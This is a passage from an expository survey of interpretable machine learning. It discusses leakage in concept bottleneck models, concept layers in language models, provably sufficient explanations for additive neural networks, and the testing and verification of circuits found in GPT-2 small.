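The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so that 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues describe models that combine rounding with independent training as free of leakage by construction, and on their datasets both scores were close to zero. Rounding alone would not be enough. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, so a bottleneck of 112 could easily hold one. Independent training does not reward the encoder for learning such a code. However, an encoder that recognises the species and looks up its attributes would also score zero, because its concept values contain no information that the true ones lack.

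Restricting the information passed through the concepts reduces accuracy. If species A and B share every concept, a rounded model cannot tell them apart. In the first experiments, the error rate on birds was four percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training. The joint bird model passed on unbounded scores. When Koh and colleagues applied a milder restriction, converting these scores into probabilities first, corrections worked better but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Concept embedding models loosen the restriction by representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number. They are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but the vector can hold more unlisted information, as the table above suggests.

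Parisini and colleagues found that strengthening concept supervision by raising λ reduced leakage, but that leakage levelled off above zero. With λ above about 10, the models began to learn the task badly.

Some designers add a side channel, an extra path from the input to the label predictor for whatever the concepts omit. This recovers accuracy and lets users see that the concepts don't explain the whole prediction. But Koh and colleagues point out that a user's correction to a concept may not fully take effect, because the side channel may carry the same concept. If a user sets "black wings" to zero, the colour can still affect the label through the side channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that trains an adversary to remove concept information from the side channel.

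Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. On the bird photographs, the models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy as concepts were removed. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes permitting "benign" leakage and training models to also predict well after someone has corrected every concept.

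Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model encodes clues about spread in the value for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade also erases those clues. Espinosa Zarlenga's training might repair the response to corrections, but the uncorrected prediction would still rest on information missing from the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. I don't think that holds for independently trained models with rounded concepts. Such a model may predict badly, but its label still follows from the concepts it lists.

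### Concepts in language models

Larger models need many more concept labels than people can provide. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four text classification tasks. They used a second model to score how closely each text matched each concept, then trained a concept layer on top of RoBERTa to reproduce the scores. The resulting model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary RoBERTa's on all four tasks and slightly higher on two.

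Much of that accuracy came from a step that Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction, which raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average. ChatGPT had written the concepts for each class separately, and the correction sets a concept's target to zero in every text from another class. If "convincing acting" is a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero. This puts the label into the concept targets, so the concept layer can reduce its training loss by predicting the class first and the concepts from it, the same reversal that the bird labels permitted.

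Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking people to rate how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most, and to choose the better of two models' explanations. The ratings can expose a badly named concept, but the comparison measures only plausibility.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. For the concepts, the company had a language model tag 44 million short passages and merged the resulting 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator to label the training text. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, the model splits the internal vector h behind each prediction into three parts:

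h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of every possible next token can be calculated exactly.

The three parts add up to h exactly only because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out. The sum would be just as exact if k were random, and the final layer receives the same vector as it would without any concepts. Training gives the concepts a role by penalising errors in predicting the labels and by sometimes dropping ε, so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily. Guide Labs recognises that a large ε would make the split exact but uninformative. It tried removing ε altogether, but kept it because capability suffered too much.

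After instruction training, k and u together supplied 89% of the contributions to the scores. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share that a person could read may be much lower. To reduce overlap between the named and unnamed parts, Guide Labs also penalises linear correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, against 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The other models were trained with two to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling-8B also generates text by a different method, so these scores don't show how much the concept layer affects performance. Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer. It found that the layer lowered performance slightly, and that this effect did not grow with the amount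 of computation.

Guide Labs ran the interpretability tests itself. In one, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. In another, the company added a concept's vector to the model's internal states, and a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 2. The average over 72 concepts was 0.03 without the addition and 1.07 with it. About a third of the concepts never became active, however large the addition. After Guide Labs trained the model to respond to such additions, the average rose to 1.25.

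These results show that many of the vectors can steer the text towards their named topics, but not that the model relied on those topics without steering. The later figure also partly reflects training for the test. None of the company's four interpretability measures tests for extra information inside the named concepts. In the company's own example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, so its calculated contribution would be correct but its name would be incomplete.

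### What has been proved

Koh and colleagues include a proof, but it concerns accuracy. It compares independent training with ordinary training when every relationship is linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution. With k concepts and d input features, and as the number of training examples grows,

excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ [(k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the label. With ten concepts, 1,000 features and ten times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, the bound is 0.1. This may help explain why concepts did no harm on the x-rays, but it would hold whether or not the encoder looked at the right part of the knee.

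The architecture of a concept bottleneck model guarantees that the label depends on the input only through the predicted concepts ĉ, unless a side channel lets other information from the input reach the label. Extending this guarantee to the encoder would require defining a concept such as "black wings" in terms of pixels. A neural network verifier could prove that the concept value stays above 0.5 under small changes to a photograph, but not that the value came from the wings.

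### Prototype networks

Prototype networks replace named concepts with examples. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird by scoring how similar its patches are to stored patches from training images, and it explains the label by showing which parts look like which stored parts. The label does follow from the scores, but the network measures similarity between internal vectors, while people judge it by eye. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression can sharply lower the similarity score of patches that look the same to a person. In the human study *HIVE* (2021), people's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of ProtoTree, a related network. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people judge 1,984 pairs of prototypes and matched image regions, and they considered only 43% of even the best method's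 pairs conceptually close. A reader can therefore misunderstand what "looks like" means even when the explanation accurately reports the network's scores.

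## Additive neural networks and explanations proved sufficient

In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder in front of the concepts remains an ordinary network. A neural additive model has no encoder. It gives each input feature a small network of its own and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the network for feature i. For a yes-or-no decision, the model outputs "yes" if the sum is zero or more. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) developed the design from generalised additive models, an older statistical method that also adds up one curve per feature. Its models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best additive models built from trees.

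Each fᵢ takes a single number, so we can plot it as a curve. Suppose a lender's model has a constant of −1, and an applicant's income adds 3 while their debts subtract 1.5. The score is 0.5, and the model approves the loan. The statement "income added 3" describes the computation exactly, and statements like it are exact whatever curves training produces. We still don't know how each small network works inside, but this matters little because the curve shows its output for every possible input.

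Additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs. For example, no additive model can compute whether exactly one of two switches is on, because the effect of each switch depends on the other.

The contributions also don't reveal which features the decision is sensitive to. If the debt curve falls steeply just above the applicant's current debts, a slightly larger debt would have reversed the decision, but the figure of −1.5 doesn't show this. Finding these features requires examining the curves around the applicant's values as well as at them.

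### Features that are enough for a decision

A sufficient explanation answers that question with a set S of features. Fix the features in S at their values in the input x, and let all the others vary within a stated range. S is sufficient if the prediction never changes:

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z within a distance ε of x

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. It is an ordinary network, not an additive one, with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

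h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The network picks class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so it picks class 1. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₃ at 3, h₂ is 0 and the network picks class 1 for every permitted value of x₂, so x₁ and x₃ together are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone. If only x₁ is fixed, for instance, x₂ = 4 and x₃ = 0 give h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, so the network picks class 2.

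The guarantee depends on the range. If x₂ could go up to 6, h₂ would reach 2, and the network would switch to class 2. The explanation is not unique either, since the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are also sufficient. A user who saw only the original pair might wrongly conclude that the network ignored x₂.

Kolárik and colleagues prefer explanations that state a condition, such as x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. This condition guarantees class 1 for every input that meets it, whereas the pair covers only inputs with exactly the same two values. It is also closer to how the network works, because it is the condition under which h₂ is always 0.

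The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features.

In an additive model, a subset-minimal sufficient explanation can be larger than the smallest one. Let a feature's worst drop be the most that its curve can fall below its current value within the range. Suppose the score is 4.5 above the decision boundary, and the worst drops of three features are 4, 2 and 2. Freeing the last two lowers the score by at most 4, which leaves it at least 0.5 above the boundary, so feature 1 alone is sufficient. Now suppose a search starts with all three features fixed and tries to free them one by one, beginning with feature 1. It can free feature 1, because that lowers the score by at most 4. Freeing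 either of the others as well could lower the score by 6, so the search stops with features 2 and 3 fixed. This explanation is subset-minimal, but it uses two features when one is enough.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

For a general network, a list of each feature's worst drop would not be enough. Two features that don't change the prediction when they vary separately may reverse it when they vary together, so a program may have to test sets of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, and each test is a query to a neural network verifier, which can take exponential time.

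Computer scientists place this problem a level above NP-complete problems. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, even if it is hard to find, whereas checking a proposed set here is hard because it requires ruling out every change to the free features.

Most researchers therefore settle for subset-minimal sets. The usual greedy method starts with every feature fixed, frees each in turn, and keeps it free if the verifier proves that the prediction still holds. This takes one query per feature, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tested, as in the example.

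### Sorting features by their worst drop

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use the fact that the worst drops in an additive model add up when each feature has its own range, as in their experiments. All the free features can then reach their worst values at once. The best features to fix are those with the largest drops, because replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger drop can only reduce the total drop from the free ones. So if the five features with the largest drops are not sufficient, no other set of five is.

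The first stage of the algorithm sorts the features. Calculating the exact lowest point of each curve usually takes too much computation, so the algorithm starts with rough lower and upper limits for it. It then tests whether the curve stays above the midpoint of those limits throughout the range, and either answer halves the interval between them. The algorithm repeats this until the intervals for different features no longer overlap, which is enough to sort them. It can process all the curves at the same time, and with some shortcuts it often needed only three queries per feature.

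The second stage is a binary search along the sorted list. With 23 features, the program first tests whether the top 12 are sufficient. If they are, it tests the top six; if not, a longer list. The search finds the smallest set in at most five tests, compared with 23 for the greedy method and up to eight million for a search through every set. In the example with three features, the program would test features 1 and 2 together, then feature 1 alone, and stop.

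Bassan and colleagues prove that the result is always cardinally minimal. They also show that the problem can still be hard, since even a network with a single input can encode a difficult logic puzzle. Separating two features with almost equal drops can also take many halvings. Neither problem caused much trouble in the experiments, where each feature's network had three hidden layers and about 6,400 parameters.

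The experiments used three tables of data, on breast tumours, loan repayment (CREDIT) and home-equity borrowers (HELOC). The figures below are the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it, over 50 inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Features | Sorted search | Greedy, in listed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
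| CREDIT | 20 | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| HELOC | 23 | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The largest gap, on Breast Cancer, probably overstates the advantage. The experiments had a 600-second time limit, and both greedy averages are slightly above it, which suggests that most of those searches ran out of time before testing every feature. On CREDIT, a greedy search in a sensible order found sets of almost the same size, so the gain was mainly speed. On HELOC, the sorted search was slower than both greedy methods but found much smaller sets.

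The explanations also depend heavily on the range. For Breast Cancer, the features could move by only 0.01 on the rescaled inputs. When Bassan and colleagues widened this to 0.5, the average explanation grew from 4.0 features to 9.8. On HELOC, widening the range from 0.1 to 0.5 doubled the average from 2.8 features to 5.6. Both explanations of a decision are correct, but a user who sees one without its range cannot tell how much change in the other features the proof covers.

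### Reading the curves without a proof

People normally interpret additive models by sampling each curve at many points and plotting it. To test whether sampling is enough, Bassan and colleagues ran their method again with 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier query. This took five to seven seconds per input and gave smaller explanations, with 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of these explanations as sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC, so sampling did not reliably establish sufficiency even though the models were additive.

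Bassan and colleagues blame peaks and dips that fall between the samples. That may be only part of the reason, because a dip would have to be extremely narrow to fall between 1,000 points on one curve. Some of the replaced queries involved many free features at once, and 1,000 points cover the combinations of 10 or 20 features very sparsely. Someone who carefully found the lowest point of each curve and added up the drops might do better than this experiment suggests. The result is still a reason for caution about sampling, which most explanation methods without a proof use to decide that a set of features is sufficient.

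Bassan and colleagues also describe a mistake that finer sampling would not prevent. In their HELOC model, a reader who looked only at the contributions for one borrower might conclude that a single feature determined the decision, even though a small change to either of two other features could reverse it.

A sufficient explanation can also leave out the feature that contributed most. Suppose feature A adds 5 to the score and its curve is flat throughout the range, while feature B adds 1 but would subtract 6 at a nearby value. The score is 6. Letting A vary doesn't change the score, but letting B vary could lower it by 7 and overturn the decision. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore B alone, although A supplied five-sixths of the score. This explanation correctly identifies what could overturn the decision, but the curves better show how the model reached its score.

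The ranges can also include impossible inputs. The Breast Cancer data record both the radius and the area of cell nuclei, and the definition allows one to rise while the other falls. An explanation may therefore include a feature solely because, without it, the prediction could change for tumours that could not exist.

### Interactions between features

A purely additive model cannot represent interactions, so Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study models that also have networks for groups of features:

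F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

The sum runs over groups T, each containing one or more features. The model's order is the size of the largest group.

Sorting no longer works here. Suppose two features share a network whose output falls by 5 only if both change. Freeing either one alone can't lower the output, but freeing both can lower it by 5, so no single number per feature can capture the effect.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that for some fixed order, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard as it is for general networks. The proof takes a logical formula made of short conditions joined by "or" and turns each condition into a group that outputs 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With a constant of −½, the model answers "yes" exactly when the formula is true, so finding a smallest sufficient set would solve a logic problem already known to be this hard. The theorem does not specify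 the order, so it does not settle whether the problem is this hard for pairs, which nearly all of the experiments use. The result also concerns only the worst case.

They offer two ways around it. One is to keep the interactions sparse. The program merges groups that share features, directly or through other groups. The merged groups have no features in common, so their worst drops add up as before. Within each merged group, the program needs a worst drop for every combination of free features, which is 15 for a group of four and 63 for a group of six. An optimisation program then chooses the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total drop within the margin. It runs once with the verifier's upper limits on the drops and once with the lower limits, and the verifier tightens the limits until both runs give a set of the same size.

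The other way is to demand more of an explanation. Under what Refaeli and colleagues call strong sufficiency, the prediction must hold even if different groups use different values for the same free feature. In their example, features 1 and 3 are fixed, feature 2 can be 0 or 1, and two groups share feature 2:

| Value of feature 2 | First group | Second group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
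| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is positive either way, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient in the ordinary sense. They are not strongly sufficient, because the stricter definition allows a value of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, even though no real input combines these values. Any set that meets the stricter definition is therefore sufficient, but it may fix more features than necessary. The stricter definition lets the program calculate each group's drops separately, even when groups overlap.

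The experiments used nine datasets and a range of 0.1. For three of those datasets, this table compares the new method with a greedy search that frees the least sensitive features first. Explanation size is the average share of features fixed. The new method uses strong sufficiency for the models with all pairs and ordinary sufficiency for the sparse ones.

| Dataset | Interactions | Accuracy | Size, new | Size, greedy | Time, new | Time, greedy |
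|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | All pairs | 67.4% | 50.6% | 39.9% | 26 s | 1,806 s |
| COMPAS | Sparse | 68.0% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 s | 168 s |
| HELOC | All pairs | 72.5% | 38.4% | 77.5% | 910 s | 3,600 s |
| HELOC | Sparse | 74.1% | 21.1% | 62.3% | 710 s | 3,216 s |
| California Housing | All pairs | 88.9% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 72 s | 18 s |
| California Housing | Sparse | 87.8% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s |

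The sparse models look like the better choice. Their explanations are the smallest possible, and they were also slightly more accurate than the models with all pairs on COMPAS and HELOC. Strong sufficiency was much faster than the greedy search on COMPAS but gave larger explanations. The HELOC comparison is hard to judge because the greedy search's average times are close to an hour, which suggests that many searches did not finish. On California Housing, which has only eight features, the greedy search was faster, and its explanations were smaller for the model with all pairs and almost the same size for the sparse one.

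Refaeli and colleagues found modest gains in accuracy from adding interactions to purely additive models, although they describe the models with interactions as much more accurate. Adding interactions between all pairs of features raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS. It left accuracy at 85.3% on Heart Disease, where the average time for an explanation rose from one second to more than two minutes.

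In exhaustive searches on the two smallest datasets, explanations had to be larger under the stricter definition, strong sufficiency. On Diabetes, the smallest ordinary explanation had 0.62 features on average, compared with 0.82 under strong sufficiency. On California Housing, the averages were 1.26 and 1.57. An average below one means that many explanations contained no features, because no change within the range could alter those predictions. With the sparse model for Breast Cancer, explanations averaged about half a feature, so at least half of them were empty.

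Letting features vary over a wider range gives fuller explanations, but they may be too long to help. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features in the Heart Disease dataset vary over all the values in the training data, the average explanation under strong sufficiency grew from 29% of the 13 features to 61%, or about eight features.

Models with larger groups of features quickly become impractical. On bicycle-hire data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of up to four, but the average time per explanation rose from four minutes to nearly an hour. The program produced a usable explanation for only 32% of inputs within the limit.

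The researchers imposed sparse interactions in the main experiments, which leaves open whether real data have them. As a check, they trained ordinary networks on Diabetes and Heart Disease, detected the most important interactions, and built additive models from those alone. The merged groups had at most four features, and the method found an explanation for every input. The additive models were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks. The proofs apply only to the additive models, so anyone who used these explanations for the ordinary network would be relying on an imitation of it, which is the practice Rudin criticised.

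All these results are for tables with at most 30 features. Bassan and colleagues also point out that verifiers work with small numerical tolerances and time limits, so the guarantee is slightly weaker in practice than in the theorem.

### A network that consists of readable patterns

Showing that a set of features is sufficient still requires a verifier, even with an additive model. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) constrained a network so tightly that a person can see directly that a set of features is sufficient. The network detects students who game tutoring software, for example by guessing or by extracting answers from the hints.

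The data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of actions, 708 of them as gaming. In earlier work, Paquette and two other researchers had questioned an expert and written down 13 patterns that indicate gaming. In one of them, a student searches the hints for the final one, enters a wrong answer, and then a similar wrong answer.

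Pinto and Paquette wanted a network to learn patterns in the same form. Its only learned parts are filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, with a column for each of three consecutive actions and a row for each feature of an action. During training, penalties push every weight towards 0 or 1 and discourage both large numbers of 1s and impossible combinations, such as an action that is both a request for help and an attempt at an answer. The last layer flags a sequence as gaming if it matches all the 1s in at least one filter.

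Using the vocabulary of Rizzo and colleagues, Pinto and Paquette claim "100% explanatory potential" for the filters, because nothing else in the final network is learned. The interpretation is also simple, since a sequence is flagged because it matches a pattern. That pattern is a sufficient explanation because changing the other features cannot undo the match. This holds for every possible input, not only nearby ones, provided that the smooth functions the last layer uses to approximate an exact match are steep enough. Explaining why the network did not flag a sequence takes longer, because the explanation has to show that none of the network's patterns matched.

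The constraints caused the network to stop learning repeatedly, so Pinto and Paquette restarted training 50 times and collected the filters from every round. Of the 102,400 filters, only 210 were accurate enough and not redundant, and Pinto and Paquette kept the best 132. They measured agreement with the expert's labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On new data the network scored 0.319, compared with 0.330 for the 13 expert patterns, 0.218 for an earlier machine learning model and 0.376 for another that used features based on the expert's reasoning. Pinto and Paquette say that the network did not overfit, but it scored 0.541 on the training data, which suggests that many of the patterns were partly specific to the students in that data.

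The network did not learn any of the expert's patterns. The patterns it did learn contained 12 marked features on average, while the expert's three-action patterns contained about five. The network's patterns may describe it accurately and still look arbitrary to a teacher. Pinto and Paquette had not yet evaluated the explanations. They plan to give people the patterns and ask them to predict the network's output and say which changes to a student's actions would alter it. They also suggest having a language model turn the patterns into ordinary prose, but the constraints would not cover that step.

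## Circuits found in trained networks: tested, then verified

Pinto and Paquette could read their network's patterns because they had forced it to learn in a readable form. Other researchers apply the trial-and-error strategy to the inside of networks trained without that constraint. They try to isolate a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour, and to say what each piece does.

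The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Suppose a sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model continues it with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this answer to 26 of the 144 heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's logit from the correct name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of the prompts.

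### The proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues claim that the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They sort the heads into seven groups.

| Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", register where the first one was |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Work together to pass on the same information by another route |
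| S-inhibition heads | Carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching, which swaps activations (the network's internal values) between prompts. They first run the model on a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and store each head's output. They then run it on the original prompt, but replace one head's output with the stored version along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the difference between the scores for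 "Mary" and "John" falls sharply, the head was sending important information along that route.

Three heads in the late layers caused a large fall, and two others caused a rise. The three gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. Attention weight alone is weak evidence of importance, so Wang and colleagues also examined the heads' outputs. They found that the more attention one of these heads gave a name, the more its output raised that name's score. They also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

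Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find what made the name mover heads attend to "Mary". The results pointed to four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They repeated the procedure on the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

Another experiment tested what those earlier heads pass on. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts with different position information, the score difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacements came from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place, it fell less than 8% as much. The heads evidently pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. This claim is far more specific than what a heat map shows, and the experiment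 could easily have refuted it.

Surprisingly, disabling all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

### Three requirements

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. They chose this over setting the outputs to zero because later layers may depend on the outputs' usual level.

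Let F(C) be the average score difference when only the circuit C works normally, F(M) the same for the whole model M, and C∖K the circuit without a set of heads K. The three requirements are:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K within C

minimality: for every head v in C there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large

The first gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only about 0.1. The simpler circuit would therefore rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though it omits heads that take over when others fail.

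Completeness should catch such omissions. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. An explanation that includes only one of them reproduces the output, but if we disable that circuit in both the explanation and the model, the explanation fails and the model still works. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. A search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference, and similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. Completeness is the requirement the circuit meets least well. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets had in common.

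Every head passed the minimality test, but the bar was low, since some changed the score difference by only about 1% of the original.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that cause errors. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about John, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

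None of these tests changed the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. The model can't do the task when all of those layers except the first are disabled, so the 87% includes a contribution from them that the explanation does not describe.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which heads matter but not what they do. Someone could accept all 26 heads, claim that the duplicate token heads pass on the name rather than its position, and still report the same 87%.

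*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proposes a test that also covers the role of each part. If a hypothesis about what each part of a network passes on is correct, certain activations can be swapped without making a difference. For example, if the duplicate token heads pass on only a position, their output on the original prompt should be interchangeable with their output on "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to", where the repeated name first appears in the same place. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together. Each part receives activations from a randomly chosen prompt that matches the original in whatever matters for that part under the hypothesis, and parts that supposedly don't matter receive activations from any prompt. If performance falls, the network depends on something that the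 hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

The experiment on position signals made just one such swap. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it makes many swaps together, and errors that look small one at a time can add up. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* series applied the full test to a network that checks whether brackets balance and to a small language model that continues repeated sequences. The test on the language model led the researchers to refine their account of it.

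A hypothesis can still pass the test without explaining anything. If every detail of every activation matters under the hypothesis, no swaps are allowed and performance cannot change. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when much of that detail is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it follows every route through the network separately and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

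### Scores that change with the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone who ablates a circuit has to make, including whether to remove whole heads or single connections between them, and whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

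For the GPT-2 circuit, the choices changed the result a great deal. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed connections, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. Other combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

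The percentage also depends on whether the score differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure for their circuit.

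The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores probably come from prompts where the model hardly prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The wide range in the middle half is harder to explain this way, and it matters because a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can match the model on average without working as the model does.

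Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the question being asked about a network, not that circuits are meaningless. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from known rules, so how it works is already known. One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit if its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroys the positions, but not if they are replaced with activations from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had found three search methods imperfect, but they had judged them against the circuit for zeros even though the methods used values from other inputs. All three were perfect when they were judged against the matching circuit and set to remove connections. Similarly, replacing activations with averages suits someone studying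 how GPT-2 chooses between two names, while zeros suit someone who also wants to know why it produces a name at all.

This reply explains some of the variation, but not why a circuit should suit some of its own prompts so much better than others. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaced the usual scores with formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but the researchers could remove 20% of the connections in two of the circuits with little effect.

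### Several circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit would pass if everyone agreed on one ablation and one score. They used networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Simple logic allows more than one way to do this. A network could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check whether either input is on alone.

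They found 85 circuits in this network that gave the correct answer every time. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

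As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but no network had just one labelled circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

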